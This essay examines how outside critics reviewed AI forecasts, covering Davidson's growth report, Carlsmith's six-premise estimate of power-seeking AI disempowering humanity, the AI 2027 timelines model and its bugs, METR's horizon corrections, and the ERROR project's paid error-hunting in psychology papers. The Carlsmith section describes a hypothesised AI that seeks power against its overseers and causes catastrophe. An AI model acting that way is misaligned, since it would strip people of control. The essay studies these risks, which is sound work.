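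Davidson replied by email that bringing everyone up to the incomes of today's rich would multiply world output many times. The reviewer accepted that global poverty leaves a lot of room for growth, and that people might never feel they had enough health care. He was still sure productivity would stop rising eventually, though perhaps only at 100 or 1,000 times its present level. A hundredfold rise would take more than 17 years at 30% a year, so this concession is hard to reconcile with a probability of zero. The published emails contain no revised estimate.

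The reviewer who had spent seven hours was more sympathetic, and thought a few decades of explosive growth conceivable. The reviewer took the most anyone could consume in a year to be about $4 billion, the amount Bill Gates's wealth had recently grown in a year. At 30% growth, the average person would reach that level of consumption in about 46 years, and the reviewer was unsure why anyone would want AI to do more research after that.

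Korinek questioned the quantity being forecast. He imagined two islands, one of humans who sell oil and one of AIs who sell services. The AIs' economy almost doubles every year, while the humans' grows modestly because AI services are a small part of what humans buy and the energy they use keeps getting more expensive. Measured world output covers only what humans consume and invest in. An AI take-off might therefore hardly show up in the number Davidson was forecasting, and Korinek considered this one of the most likely outcomes.

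### What Davidson changed

| Objection | Kind | Davidson's response |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek: the summary doesn't clearly separate growth that a model explains from growth it takes as given | Wording | Clarified the text |
| An economist: the draft treats explosive growth as the default | Wording | Edited the abstract |
| Korinek: every input that can accumulate matters, not only labour | Judgement | Reframed the argument |
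| Korinek: past growth may have had several unrelated causes | Judgement | Added that all the models may omit something important |
| Korinek: human output could stagnate during an AI take-off | Judgement | Noted no edit, but told Jones he wanted to develop the point |
| Jones: the tenfold ratio is misleading | Judgement | Agreed in part |
| Jones: bottlenecks would hold growth back | Judgement | Agreed they would slow it eventually, but disputed how soon |
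| An economist: people would stop wanting more | Judgement | Agreed this makes 30% growth less likely, but didn't think it ruled it out |

The economist who objected to the default illustrated his objection with his daughter, who tripled her weight in her first year and at that rate would have weighed 2.7 billion pounds at 18. Davidson replied that he had meant to present both steady and accelerating growth as possible defaults, and asked for help making that clearer.

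Davidson did not revise the 10% in any of these exchanges. None of these reviewers reported a slip, although the report contains at least one. In the appendix on Frankel's model, the printed equation for the growth of capital has K^(α−η−1), whereas the equation before it implies K^(α+η−1). The next sentence states the condition correctly, so none of Davidson's conclusions depend on the mistake. But anyone who rebuilt the model from the printed equation would get an economy in which growth always slows down.

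### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, another of the foundation's analysts, estimated in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) how likely AI systems were to take power from humanity permanently by 2070. He broke the event into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan: 65%.
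2. People have strong incentives to build them: 80%.
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use: 40%.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good: 40%.
6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential: 95%.

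Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Small disagreements compound. Raising each of the first five numbers by a tenth of its value would give 8%, and lowering each by a tenth would give 3%.

Open Philanthropy again requested the reviews, mostly from philosophers and people who worked on AI risk, and two of the reviewers stayed anonymous. The reviewers gave their own probabilities. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the total probability at 77% or more, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 forecast, put it at 65%. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002%. Most of the others fell between 0.4% and 12%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, near the bottom of that range, argued that China is already a misaligned and probably power-seeking agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military.

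In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%, although most of the reviewers had given estimates below his original 5%. His abstract mentions the increase but gives no reason for it.

A later exercise used people whom Carlsmith had not picked for their views on AI. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked 21 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests) to read the report and estimate the probability of each of his six premises. Carlsmith published the results in 2023, and the forecasters' combined probability of catastrophe was lower than his. The exercise tested his probabilities, but because the forecasters worked within his structure, they had no easy way to show that the six steps left out a route to disaster or counted one obstacle twice.

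### The Unjournal's paid evaluations

The Unjournal selects research it considers important, chooses the evaluators itself instead of letting the author choose them, and publishes their reports and numerical ratings. According to *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research using data from Unjournal.org*, it also pays for the evaluations. Evaluators can stay anonymous, and RePEc, an index of economics research, lists some only by a number.

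One of the works it chose was a 2019 book chapter on AI and growth by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which sets out the bottleneck argument that Jones had summarised for Davidson. The economists Seth Benzell and Philip Trammell evaluated the chapter under their own names in The Unjournal's *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Benzell gave it 80 out of 100 overall and Trammell 92, and both gave 80 for methods. These ratings measure the quality of the work, and neither evaluator gave a probability of explosive growth.

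One author had already corrected five mistakes in the copy of the chapter on his website, and Trammell found five more. Trammell also found an error in the proof of one of the chapter's main results on runaway growth. None of the mistakes overturned the central conclusions, but he noted that they made it harder to trust any result he had not checked.

Both evaluators also challenged judgements. Benzell objected to the assumption that people always save the same share of their income. In his own models the young do the saving, so automation that shifts income away from them can reduce investment and leave later generations poorer. He also suggested adding a small table of evidence on the key parameters, including the ease of substitution between tasks, which Jones and Davidson disagreed about.

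Trammell's main complaint was about emphasis. The equations imply that if machines did all production and all research, output would approach infinity in a finite time, however quickly new ideas became harder to find. He thought this "could have been the paper's headline result", but the paper never quite stated it and ended with the obstacles. Trammell worried that the paper made explosive growth look too remote, whereas Davidson's reviewers had worried that he made it look like the default.

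The authors agreed with all the evaluators' points and put the corrections into an edited copy online. The Unjournal does not expect a revised edition of the chapter. When the organisers announced the results in *Unjournal evaluations of Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, they thanked the authors as early adopters "who stick their necks out", so the scheme still depends partly on goodwill. It also draws on a small field, as Trammell had reviewed drafts of Davidson's report and both Joneses had commented on it.

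### Whether publishing disagreement is enough

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that outside reviewers of the foundation's AI reports had been so negative that anyone who agreed with them would not base decisions on the reports. Davidson disagreed. He wrote that some of the reviewers had objected to false precision, not to an estimate that was too high or too low. Two reviewers had assigned much lower probabilities to explosive growth than he did, and he had published his reasons for still disagreeing with them. He thought the reviews were valuable because they made it less likely that he had missed a major consideration.

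The reviews support him on that. Korinek's objection about what output measures, for example, rarely appears in the usual arguments over growth rates. Davidson also published a review that put the probability at about zero, so he can't have been looking for gentle reviewers. There is little sign of a motivated choice either. His own forecast for human-level AI was far below Cotra's, and *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, by an outside reader, describes him as more sceptical than most people at the foundation.

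The choice of reviewers limited what they examined. Growth economists were well suited to assess bottlenecks, but Davidson's 10% also depended on a forecast about AI, which rested on reports by the foundation's own staff. A reader of Carlsmith's reviews was surprised by the lack of mainstream machine learning researchers among the reviewers. In 2023, Open Philanthropy opened the question to anyone through an essay contest.

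Publishing a critique also doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The web page would look the same whether the foundation had privately lowered its estimate after reading Jones or ignored him. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an online discussion, a participant with some inside knowledge guessed that around 2020 the foundation expected transformative AI in about 30 years and put the chance of "utter AI ruin" at about 10%. The participant thought it had published its reports to advance the discussion, not to promote those beliefs, but regretted that so much had been confidential and wished that people would publish hashes of views they can't share. A hash is a short code computed from a text, which lets an author keep the text secret and later prove what it said. If Open Philanthropy had published a hash of Davidson's estimate before the reviews arrived, readers could now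 check whether he had started at 10%.

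## The AI 2027 timelines model and its outside critics

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers during 2027 and soon become far more capable than humans. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. By the group's count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. The group also published a forecasting model and its code to support the scenario's dates, and offered to pay people who found mistakes. The two critics whose work changed the model's dates the most examined it on their own initiative, unlike Open Philanthropy's reviewers, whom Open Philanthropy had chosen.

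### What the model forecasts

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". To meet that definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. Each agent must do the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, but doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running.

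The model has two methods. The time-horizon method extends the trend in METR's measurements. METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon, but Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic used the stricter 80% horizon, the length of task that a system completes four times in five instead of half the time. METR's formula connects them:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and a smaller β makes that fraction smaller.

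Jurkovic and Lifland started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had found horizons doubling every 7 months since 2019 but every 3.5 months since 2024, and the two forecasters settled on 4.5 months. They disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of work and Lifland's was ten years. They then added about 4 months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one because companies' in-house systems are ahead of their released ones.

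The gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR built. It estimates when an AI system will match the best humans on these tasks, then adds time for each difference between the benchmark and real work at an AI company.

The time-horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The gaps method gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. After they allowed for things the model left out, such as geopolitics, Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028.

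### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic thought growth in horizons might stay exponential, slow down or speed up. Lifland gave speeding up a probability of 45% and Jurkovic gave it 40%. In that case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀, all the doublings together take

T₀ + 0.9 × T₀ + 0.81 × T₀ + … = T₀ ÷ (1 − 0.9) = T₀ ÷ 0.1

The sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms, because the terms keep shrinking. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, it comes to 45 months. At that point the horizon is infinite, and the formula gives no sensible answer for any later date.

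The first n doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. Going from 15 minutes to 256 hours, which is roughly Jurkovic's 1.5 months of work, takes ten doublings. Those ten take 45 months if every doubling takes 4.5 months, and about 29 months on the accelerating curve. These figures leave out the model's other source of acceleration, AI's help with AI research, which brings the dates closer.

The curve also makes the disagreement over the required horizon much less important. Lifland's ten years is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's 1.5 months, and the extra doublings would take another 28 months at a constant rate but less than 8 months on the curve.

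The starting point hardly matters either. If today's systems could manage only tasks that take a human 15 nanoseconds, reaching 256 hours would take about 46 doublings, or about 206 months at a constant rate, but the accelerating curve would still get there in 45 months. When a Reddit user tried this starting point in the published code, the most common arrival date stayed in mid-2026. The median moved later, though only to 2035, because the simulation also includes runs without the accelerating curve.

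### FutureSearch's rival estimate

Lifland and Jurkovic asked professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch for their forecasts and published them alongside their own. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch endorsed the gaps method and explained why it still arrived at a median of January 2032. Its overall median, after adjusting for factors outside the model, was 2033.

Most of the difference comes from the gaps. The table gives each median in months of progress at the pace of 2024. Adding medians isn't strictly valid, but the totals show where the forecasters disagreed.

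| Gap between the benchmark and real work | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague goals, with no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
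| Total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

FutureSearch was the most optimistic about longer tasks, the one gap that METR's trend directly bears on. It was much more pessimistic about nearly everything else, such as how AI systems would do without an automatic test of whether their code works. RE-Bench provides such feedback, and FutureSearch noted that AI agents consulted it about ten times as often per hour as human experts did.

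This was a useful test of the judgements in the gaps method. But like the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's six premises, FutureSearch worked within the structure it was given, and it had no particular reason to look for bugs in the code.

### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the model's write-up. Titotal worked on it unpaid, in spare time, using the public write-up and about 300 lines of code. Lifland answered questions and checked a draft for factual errors.

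Titotal mainly criticized the accelerating curve, and thought none of the write-up's reasons for it supported this particular shape. One reason was that going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier for people than going from one day to two days. Titotal answered that an amateur can do a week's programming by following tutorials, while a year-long project needs real experience, and that AI systems have fewer examples of long projects to learn from. Another reason was that companies had started releasing their systems sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this makes the public trend look steeper than the real one, which is a reason to expect slower growth.

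Titotal also showed that METR's data fit very different forecasts. Two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, fitted the data about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months for the same date. Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible rationale. Their predictions for the arrival of a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

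The simulation drew most of its inputs at random from a range, but it fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes and made each doubling take 10% less time than the last. The starting horizon has little effect. Starting from 30 minutes would save 4.5 months if every doubling took the same time, and less than 2 months with the speedup. The 10% figure matters more, since reaching 256 hours takes about 29 months at 10%, 36 at 5% and 24 at 15%. The write-up gave no particular reason for choosing 10%.

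In the gaps method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and predicted that AI would match the best humans in 2026. Titotal read the code and found that the simulation used a range of dates that each forecaster had typed in, not this prediction. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, much wider than the one from the fitted curve. Titotal accused the write-up of falsehood for omitting this input, then found it in one of the tables, withdrew the accusation and apologised. Titotal still thought the write-up implied that the model used the fitted curve.

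A graph on the AI 2027 website had a similar problem. It showed horizons rising steeply past METR's data points. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. Lifland confirmed that the model hadn't produced the curve, which was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. One data point was also plotted at 30 minutes instead of 15. The AI Futures Project explained its use of horizons in a blog post, *Beyond The Last Horizon*. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the AI 2027 story, both later pointed to new AI systems landing near the curve as support for the forecast, though Kokotajlo added that it was "way too early to call".

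Titotal's most productive test was to run the model backwards. The simulation assumes that AI tools already make AI research a little faster, and that the help keeps growing until the superhuman coder arrives. In Lifland's version, a typical run starts with research going 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI and ends at 8.5 times. The code filled in the values between them with

speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^f

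where f is the fraction of the way to the superhuman coder. Before the start date f is negative, so the speed-up falls below 1. For 2022 titotal got about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate in the write-up was that AI tools had made progress in algorithms 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

Titotal concluded that the equation was unjustified. Lifland later said it was a bug. He had meant to apply the growth only to the extra speed that AI adds:

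speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^f

Halfway to the superhuman coder, the intended formula gives 1.87, whereas the published code gave 3.06. The intended formula also never falls below 1, however far back it runs. Lifland supported his account of what he had intended by noting that the code stored these inputs with the 1 already subtracted, which would have been odd if he had meant the formula as coded. Re-running the code would have reproduced the bug along with the published dates. Rebuilding the model from the write-up couldn't have exposed the mistake to an outsider either, because the write-up didn't spell out the intended formula. Titotal found it by comparing the code's output with something its authors already believed about the past.

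### The replies

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied within days. They thanked titotal, promised several corrections and paid a $500 bounty, a small version of what the ERROR project does for published research. They didn't expect the corrections to move their overall median significantly, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that they might.

In a much longer reply in December 2025, the team agreed that the data fit many different curves and said titotal's section on this would have suited the team's own blog. It dropped the argument about earlier releases and admitted that the RE-Bench section had little point and was partly the result of a deadline. It also reported a separate bug in the curve on the public graph. The code had made each doubling of the logarithm of the horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon, which put the curve at the edge of what the model's simulations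 produced.

The team added that the wrong graph had understated its case, because the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model. New AI systems would have looked even further ahead of the real forecast. That may be true, but readers of the graph had no way of knowing it.

The team defended the accelerating curve and now thought it should have given it more than 45%. It argued mainly that an AI system better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because the horizon depends on how long humans take. If progress can produce such a system in a finite time, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. The team also argued that long projects depend on planning and noticing mistakes, and that these skills carry over from one long project to another better than specialist knowledge does.

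These are reasonable arguments for some acceleration eventually, but they don't establish when it starts or how strong it is. Titotal had calculated that the curve takes only about five weeks to go from a horizon of 1,000 years to one of 10,000 years, and asked what could improve so much when the company would barely have time to train a new system. The reply doesn't address that example.

The team's better answer to the 15-nanosecond problem was that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because on an accelerating curve a less capable system improves more slowly. If the curve is extended backwards in this way, getting from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. The published code didn't make this adjustment, so a user who changed only the starting horizon got a misleading result.

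The two sides also disagreed about what an uncertain model is good for. The team said people have to make decisions that depend on when advanced AI arrives, such as whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Titotal offered no alternative model and recommended plans that would work whatever happens. In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that a bad model can be worse than none and gave Reinhart and Rogoff's debt paper as an example. Some members of the team later wrote a joint statement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world much more slowly.

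### How far each critic moved the date

The team accepted corrections from two outsiders, titotal and Peter Johnson, and paid each $500. Their corrections, together with a few smaller fixes the team found itself, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Johnson's contribution was larger and came first. In an update dated 7 May 2025, Lifland credited him with suggesting or inspiring every change, though he noted that Johnson didn't necessarily endorse them. The median moved by 18 months, from August 2027 to February 2029. The biggest change added 13 months by itself. It made the model better account for diminishing returns in research, where each further step takes more effort than the last. Another change added 5 months by making acceleration less likely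 at short horizons and more likely at long ones. The gaps method's forecast moved by 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030.

Fixing the bug that titotal's test exposed moved the date by the remaining 9 months, from February to November 2029. About two-thirds of the total shift therefore came from Johnson and one-third from titotal, although titotal's critique got most of the attention. Johnson mainly persuaded the team to change a judgement about how research works, whereas Lifland described the bug as a slip. Titotal's objections to the accelerating curve took up much more of the critique than the bug did, but they didn't move the date.

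Few readers could have followed this at the time. The team put the May update online in June without announcing it, and Lifland apologised for this. By then, titotal had written most of the critique about the older version.

### The rewrite and the new data

On 31 December 2025 the group replaced the model with the AI Futures Model. Several of the changes match titotal's complaints. The new model has no RE-Bench stage and lets the strength of the acceleration vary, and a web page lets anyone change the inputs and see the results. The typical acceleration is slightly weaker, at 8% per doubling. With the old first doubling of 4.5 months, that would put the infinite horizon 56 months away instead of 45. The new model also forecasts a somewhat easier milestone, the "automated coder", which is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

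The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its forecasters' past medians for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, which he attributed to corrections to the model and to evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down ("downlift"). It moved to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to the end of 2030 over the same nine months, and he said in November that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario. So criticism explains only part of the delay.

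In 2026 new data moved the forecasts earlier. AI Productivity (2026), a news site, reported that the group's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in its first update of the year, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The first reason it gave was a switch to METR's newer measurements. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had expanded the set of test tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take humans eight hours or more. Nobody had found a new fault in the forecasting model, yet both forecasts had moved about 18 months earlier in under four months, as far as Johnson had moved the old model later.

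In its update for the second quarter, the group stopped relying on time horizons alone. It wrote that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and that disagreements about acceleration lead to vastly different forecasts. Titotal had made much the same point a year earlier. The group now gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder requires an uplift of about 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The original code had failed to calculate uplift minus 1.

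These new inputs also have weaknesses. Kokotajlo bases the growth rate partly on Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, and he says employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. Lifland still sets his dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, but the gap is smaller than before because the group has tested the new model more thoroughly.

### METR's correction

The forecasts also depend on the accuracy of METR's measurements. In March 2026 METR removed a penalty on steep curves that had inflated its 50% horizons for recent systems. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the penalty had generally lowered 80% horizons, which AI 2027 used. The correction would therefore have given the AI 2027 model a slightly longer starting horizon and an earlier date, even though it made recent systems look less capable in METR's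 headline figures.

METR made the problem public, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) lists the correction among its published work. METR also shares data, and outsiders had been fitting their own curves to it. One of them, Gus Hamilton, used a type of curve from survival analysis, which METR then included in its own comparison. Another outsider's analysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached the conclusion in its title, which titotal had also reached. In the discussion below it, its author added that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

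The penalty was small compared with the uncertainty in the task lengths. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. It found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. Correcting for this noise might lower the 50% horizons of the best systems by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, though METR couldn't rule out that it would have no effect. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

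### Whether anyone bent the forecast

One reader of the exchange suspected that the technical details were free parameters, tuned to support what the forecasters already believed. Lifland replied that he had tried not to tune the inputs to his existing beliefs, "though I of course probably implicitly did to some extent". He agreed that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast.

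The write-up had no prominent warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuition. Lifland said he hesitated to add one because some readers might then dismiss the model altogether, but that this might be "motivated reasoning" in favour of what he had already done. The team added the warning in December. The scenario's title is open to a similar complaint. In the discussion of *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic objected that the title named a year earlier than the forecasters' stated medians. The reply was that 2027 was roughly their most likely single year. Both can be true because the distributions have long tails, which pull the median later than the peak. The team still chose the earlier and more dramatic summary for the title.

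The large corrections to the model also all pushed the date later. This doesn't necessarily mean anyone cheated. Eliasson and Fosgerau showed for railways and roads that errors can run in one direction if people select the forecasts that err that way. A model that predicted 2045 with just as many mistakes would probably not have drawn a million visitors, or a physicist willing to spend weeks of spare time on it.

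There is good evidence that the model was not simply tuned to its makers' beliefs, because it surprised both Lifland and Kokotajlo and moved their forecasts in opposite directions. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than he expected. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028, mainly because he found the gaps method persuasive. Lifland also published an overall median of 2030, later than either of his methods gave, and put FutureSearch's 2032 forecast at the top of the page.

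The bug is perhaps the best evidence that the team wasn't deliberately distorting the model. It made the forecast date 9 months earlier, but it also made the accelerating curve, the assumption the team most needed to defend, fit past data badly. The curve fits much better with the bug fixed. Someone trying to promote the curve would have checked it against past data and found the mistake. The team admitted that it hadn't run this check before publishing, and that the good fit after the fix was partly luck.

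The record therefore shows slips, many judgements and a forecaster who suspected himself of some bias, but no sign that anyone changed an input after seeing a result they disliked. An outsider would need the team's earlier runs to rule that out. The team has since started to guard against it. Before choosing the new model's acceleration, Lifland estimated how hard doublings would be at different horizons without working out what his estimates implied for the forecast. The estimates suggested that the curve was too steep at short horizons compared with long ones, but he kept it because he found no better curve that was equally simple. In the 2026 update, the forecasters said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, but they disclosed that Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before he set his inputs.

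## The ERROR project: paying for errors in published research

The AI 2027 team paid its two critics $500 each for mistakes they had already found. Software companies advertise such payments in advance, and in 2024 three psychology researchers, Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern and Ruben Arslan of Leipzig University, began doing the same for scientific papers. Their project is called ERROR, short for Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research. Many of the papers it checks rely on statistical models, though they are not forecasts. The organisers have had to decide what counts as an error, who judges it and how much to pay for it.

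### How a software bounty works

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes rules about which of its products outsiders may attack and how much it will pay. A hacker who finds a weakness sends in a report, ideally with a "proof of concept", a short demonstration that triggers the weakness. The company's staff repeat the demonstration, pay according to how serious the weakness is, and fix it. The company pays nothing for weaknesses that its staff can't reproduce or that fall outside the rules.

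In *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, Walshe and Simpson counted more than 200 public programmes on platforms such as HackerOne by July 2019. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, reported a year's payouts of $81 million and an average bounty of $1,090 in its *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026*.

A proof of concept keeps arguments short because it shows whether the weakness can be reproduced. Software maintainers interviewed for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review* (2024) stressed how much they need one. They also described the pressure of reviewing reports, and earlier research had found that hackers and maintainers argue over severity, which determines the payment. Invalid reports are common enough that Zheng (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, used language models to study why reviewers reject them.

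### What the psychologists changed

Elson's favourite example of why science needs bounties is the Reinhart and Rogoff debt paper. Thomas Herndon found its spreadsheet error three years after publication, while trying to reproduce the results for a class assignment. In Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024), Elson said, "we cannot seriously rely on coincidental discovery of errors".

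He and his colleagues choose psychology papers published since January 2015 that other researchers still cite often. They ask the authors for permission, then assign an expert to check the text, data and code. Errors include mistakes in the code, text that misdescribes the code, inaccurate citations, and statistical analyses that don't support the conclusions. The authors can reply to the expert's report. A third person then judges how serious the errors are and whether the authors should seek a correction, and the project publishes the documents.

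A fund at the University of Bern gave the project 250,000 Swiss francs (about $289,000) for four years. Reviewers get up to 1,000 francs per paper, plus a bonus of up to 2,500 francs, which is larger for more serious errors. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Cash reward for finding errors in influential articles*, a reviewer who finds nothing still gets at least $285. Authors get 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

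The team planned to review 100 papers. If every reviewer earned the full 1,000 francs and every author earned 500, that would cost 150,000 francs and leave 100,000 for bonuses, enough for 40 at the maximum rate. This assumes the budget didn't also have to pay staff.

In a software bounty, a hacker who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. ERROR's reviewers take much less risk because they are paid for looking. But the project has to find a reviewer for each paper, so it can't benefit from thousands of strangers searching for errors on their own.

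Paying by severity also gives reviewers a reason to exaggerate errors and authors a reason to play them down. Having someone else decide the severity helps with both problems. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog imagined a simpler fraud, in which an author plants a mistake, tells a friend where to find it and splits the bounty. The organisers answered that they don't let authors nominate their own papers or reviewers, and that a few thousand francs would be a poor reward for damaging a well-known paper.

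### The first reviews

The first report, in May 2024, covered a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa. He had reviewed studies that used a test in which people must stop themselves from responding to a signal, and found that about 40% of them had set it up badly. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University, checked a tenth of the papers Wessel had reviewed. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some overlooked papers and some wrongly copied values, none of which affected the result.

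In *Bounty hunting for blunders*, The Transmitter's interview with both men, Wessel said his trainees next re-checked every paper in the review, found more mistakes and made some new ones. Nature reported that he then ran a simulation, which put the chance that at least one error remained at 96%. If errors slip through independently of one another, the chance that none is left is e^(−m), where m is the average number remaining. A 4% chance gives an m of about 3. Three wrong values in a large table are harmless here, but a paper can pass a careful check and still contain errors.

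The most serious finding so far concerns a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues on police killings in the United States. They compared regions using the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair, for example, Black or white faces with pleasant or unpleasant words. One version measures racial prejudice, and another measures how strongly people associate Black faces with weapons. The paper reported that police killed disproportionately many Black people in regions where white residents scored higher on these tests, even after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the population.

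The analysis measured "disproportionately" as a difference between two proportions. This was a flaw because the difference doesn't fully remove the effect of how many Black people live in a region. Suppose, for example, that everywhere in the country, the Black share of the people police kill is twice the Black share of the population. Where Black people make up 10% of residents, they are 20% of those killed, a difference of 10 percentage points. Where they make up 40% of residents, they are 80% of those killed, a difference of 40 points. The disproportion is the same in both places, but the measure is four times as large in the second. Anything that is higher where more Black people live, including white residents' test scores, would then seem to predict disproportionate killing.

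*Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* describes a reanalysis using a model that handled the population share better. The link with racial prejudice was no longer statistically significant, but the link with the weapons stereotype was. ERROR classed this as a major error affecting a core conclusion and recommended that the authors ask the journal for a correction, though it could not require them to.

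This fault is hard to classify as a slip or a judgement. Nobody mistyped anything, and a researcher could choose a difference over a ratio in good faith. But the paper claimed that its result held regardless of the population's make-up, and anyone with the data could test that claim. The test took the place of a proof of concept. It was weaker evidence, since a result that loses statistical significance may still be true, but it showed that the paper hadn't supported its claim.

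A review of a 2017 paper by Samantha Joel and colleagues, who had tried to predict romantic attraction with machine learning, was much gentler. The reviewer, Florian Pargent, re-ran the analysis and found small errors, such as a count of 38 predictors where there were 40. He also objected that the paper had estimated the model's accuracy by a method that tends to overstate it. According to *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, this didn't matter because the paper's conclusions rested on a tougher test, which used a separate group of people.

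### One paper in eight

By August 2024, the team had selected 134 papers and had authors' agreement to review 17 of them, about 13%. Most of the other authors didn't answer. Some no longer had their data, and some said the law prevented them from sharing it. Elson said there are technical ways around the legal problem, but he doesn't press people.

In a letter that Gelman published in *The ERROR project* in July 2025, Elson gave two reasons for requiring authors' consent: data and code often aren't available without their help, and researchers would be less willing to tolerate the project if it reviewed them against their will. He acknowledged that this requirement means many highly cited papers will never be checked.

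This makes it hard to learn how common errors are, which Elson, Hussey and colleagues name in *ERЯOR* as one of the project's two goals. Suppose that 30 out of every 100 influential papers contain a major error. If authors agree to a review for one in five of the sound papers but only one in twenty of the faulty ones, the project will review 14 sound papers and one or two faulty ones. It will then put the rate of major errors at about 10%, a third of the true figure. Nobody knows whether authors with faulty papers really agree less often. An author who doesn't know about a mistake has no reason to refuse a review, and Hehman's team did agree to one. But a lab that has lost its data is probably also careless in other ways, and it can't take part even if it wants to.

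The first paper was an especially favourable case. Wessel had been at college with Elson and discussed with him which paper to submit. Wessel picked one he had written alone, so that no former student would be hurt if the review went badly. That was considerate, and reasonable for a trial run, but it isn't a way to find the worst papers.

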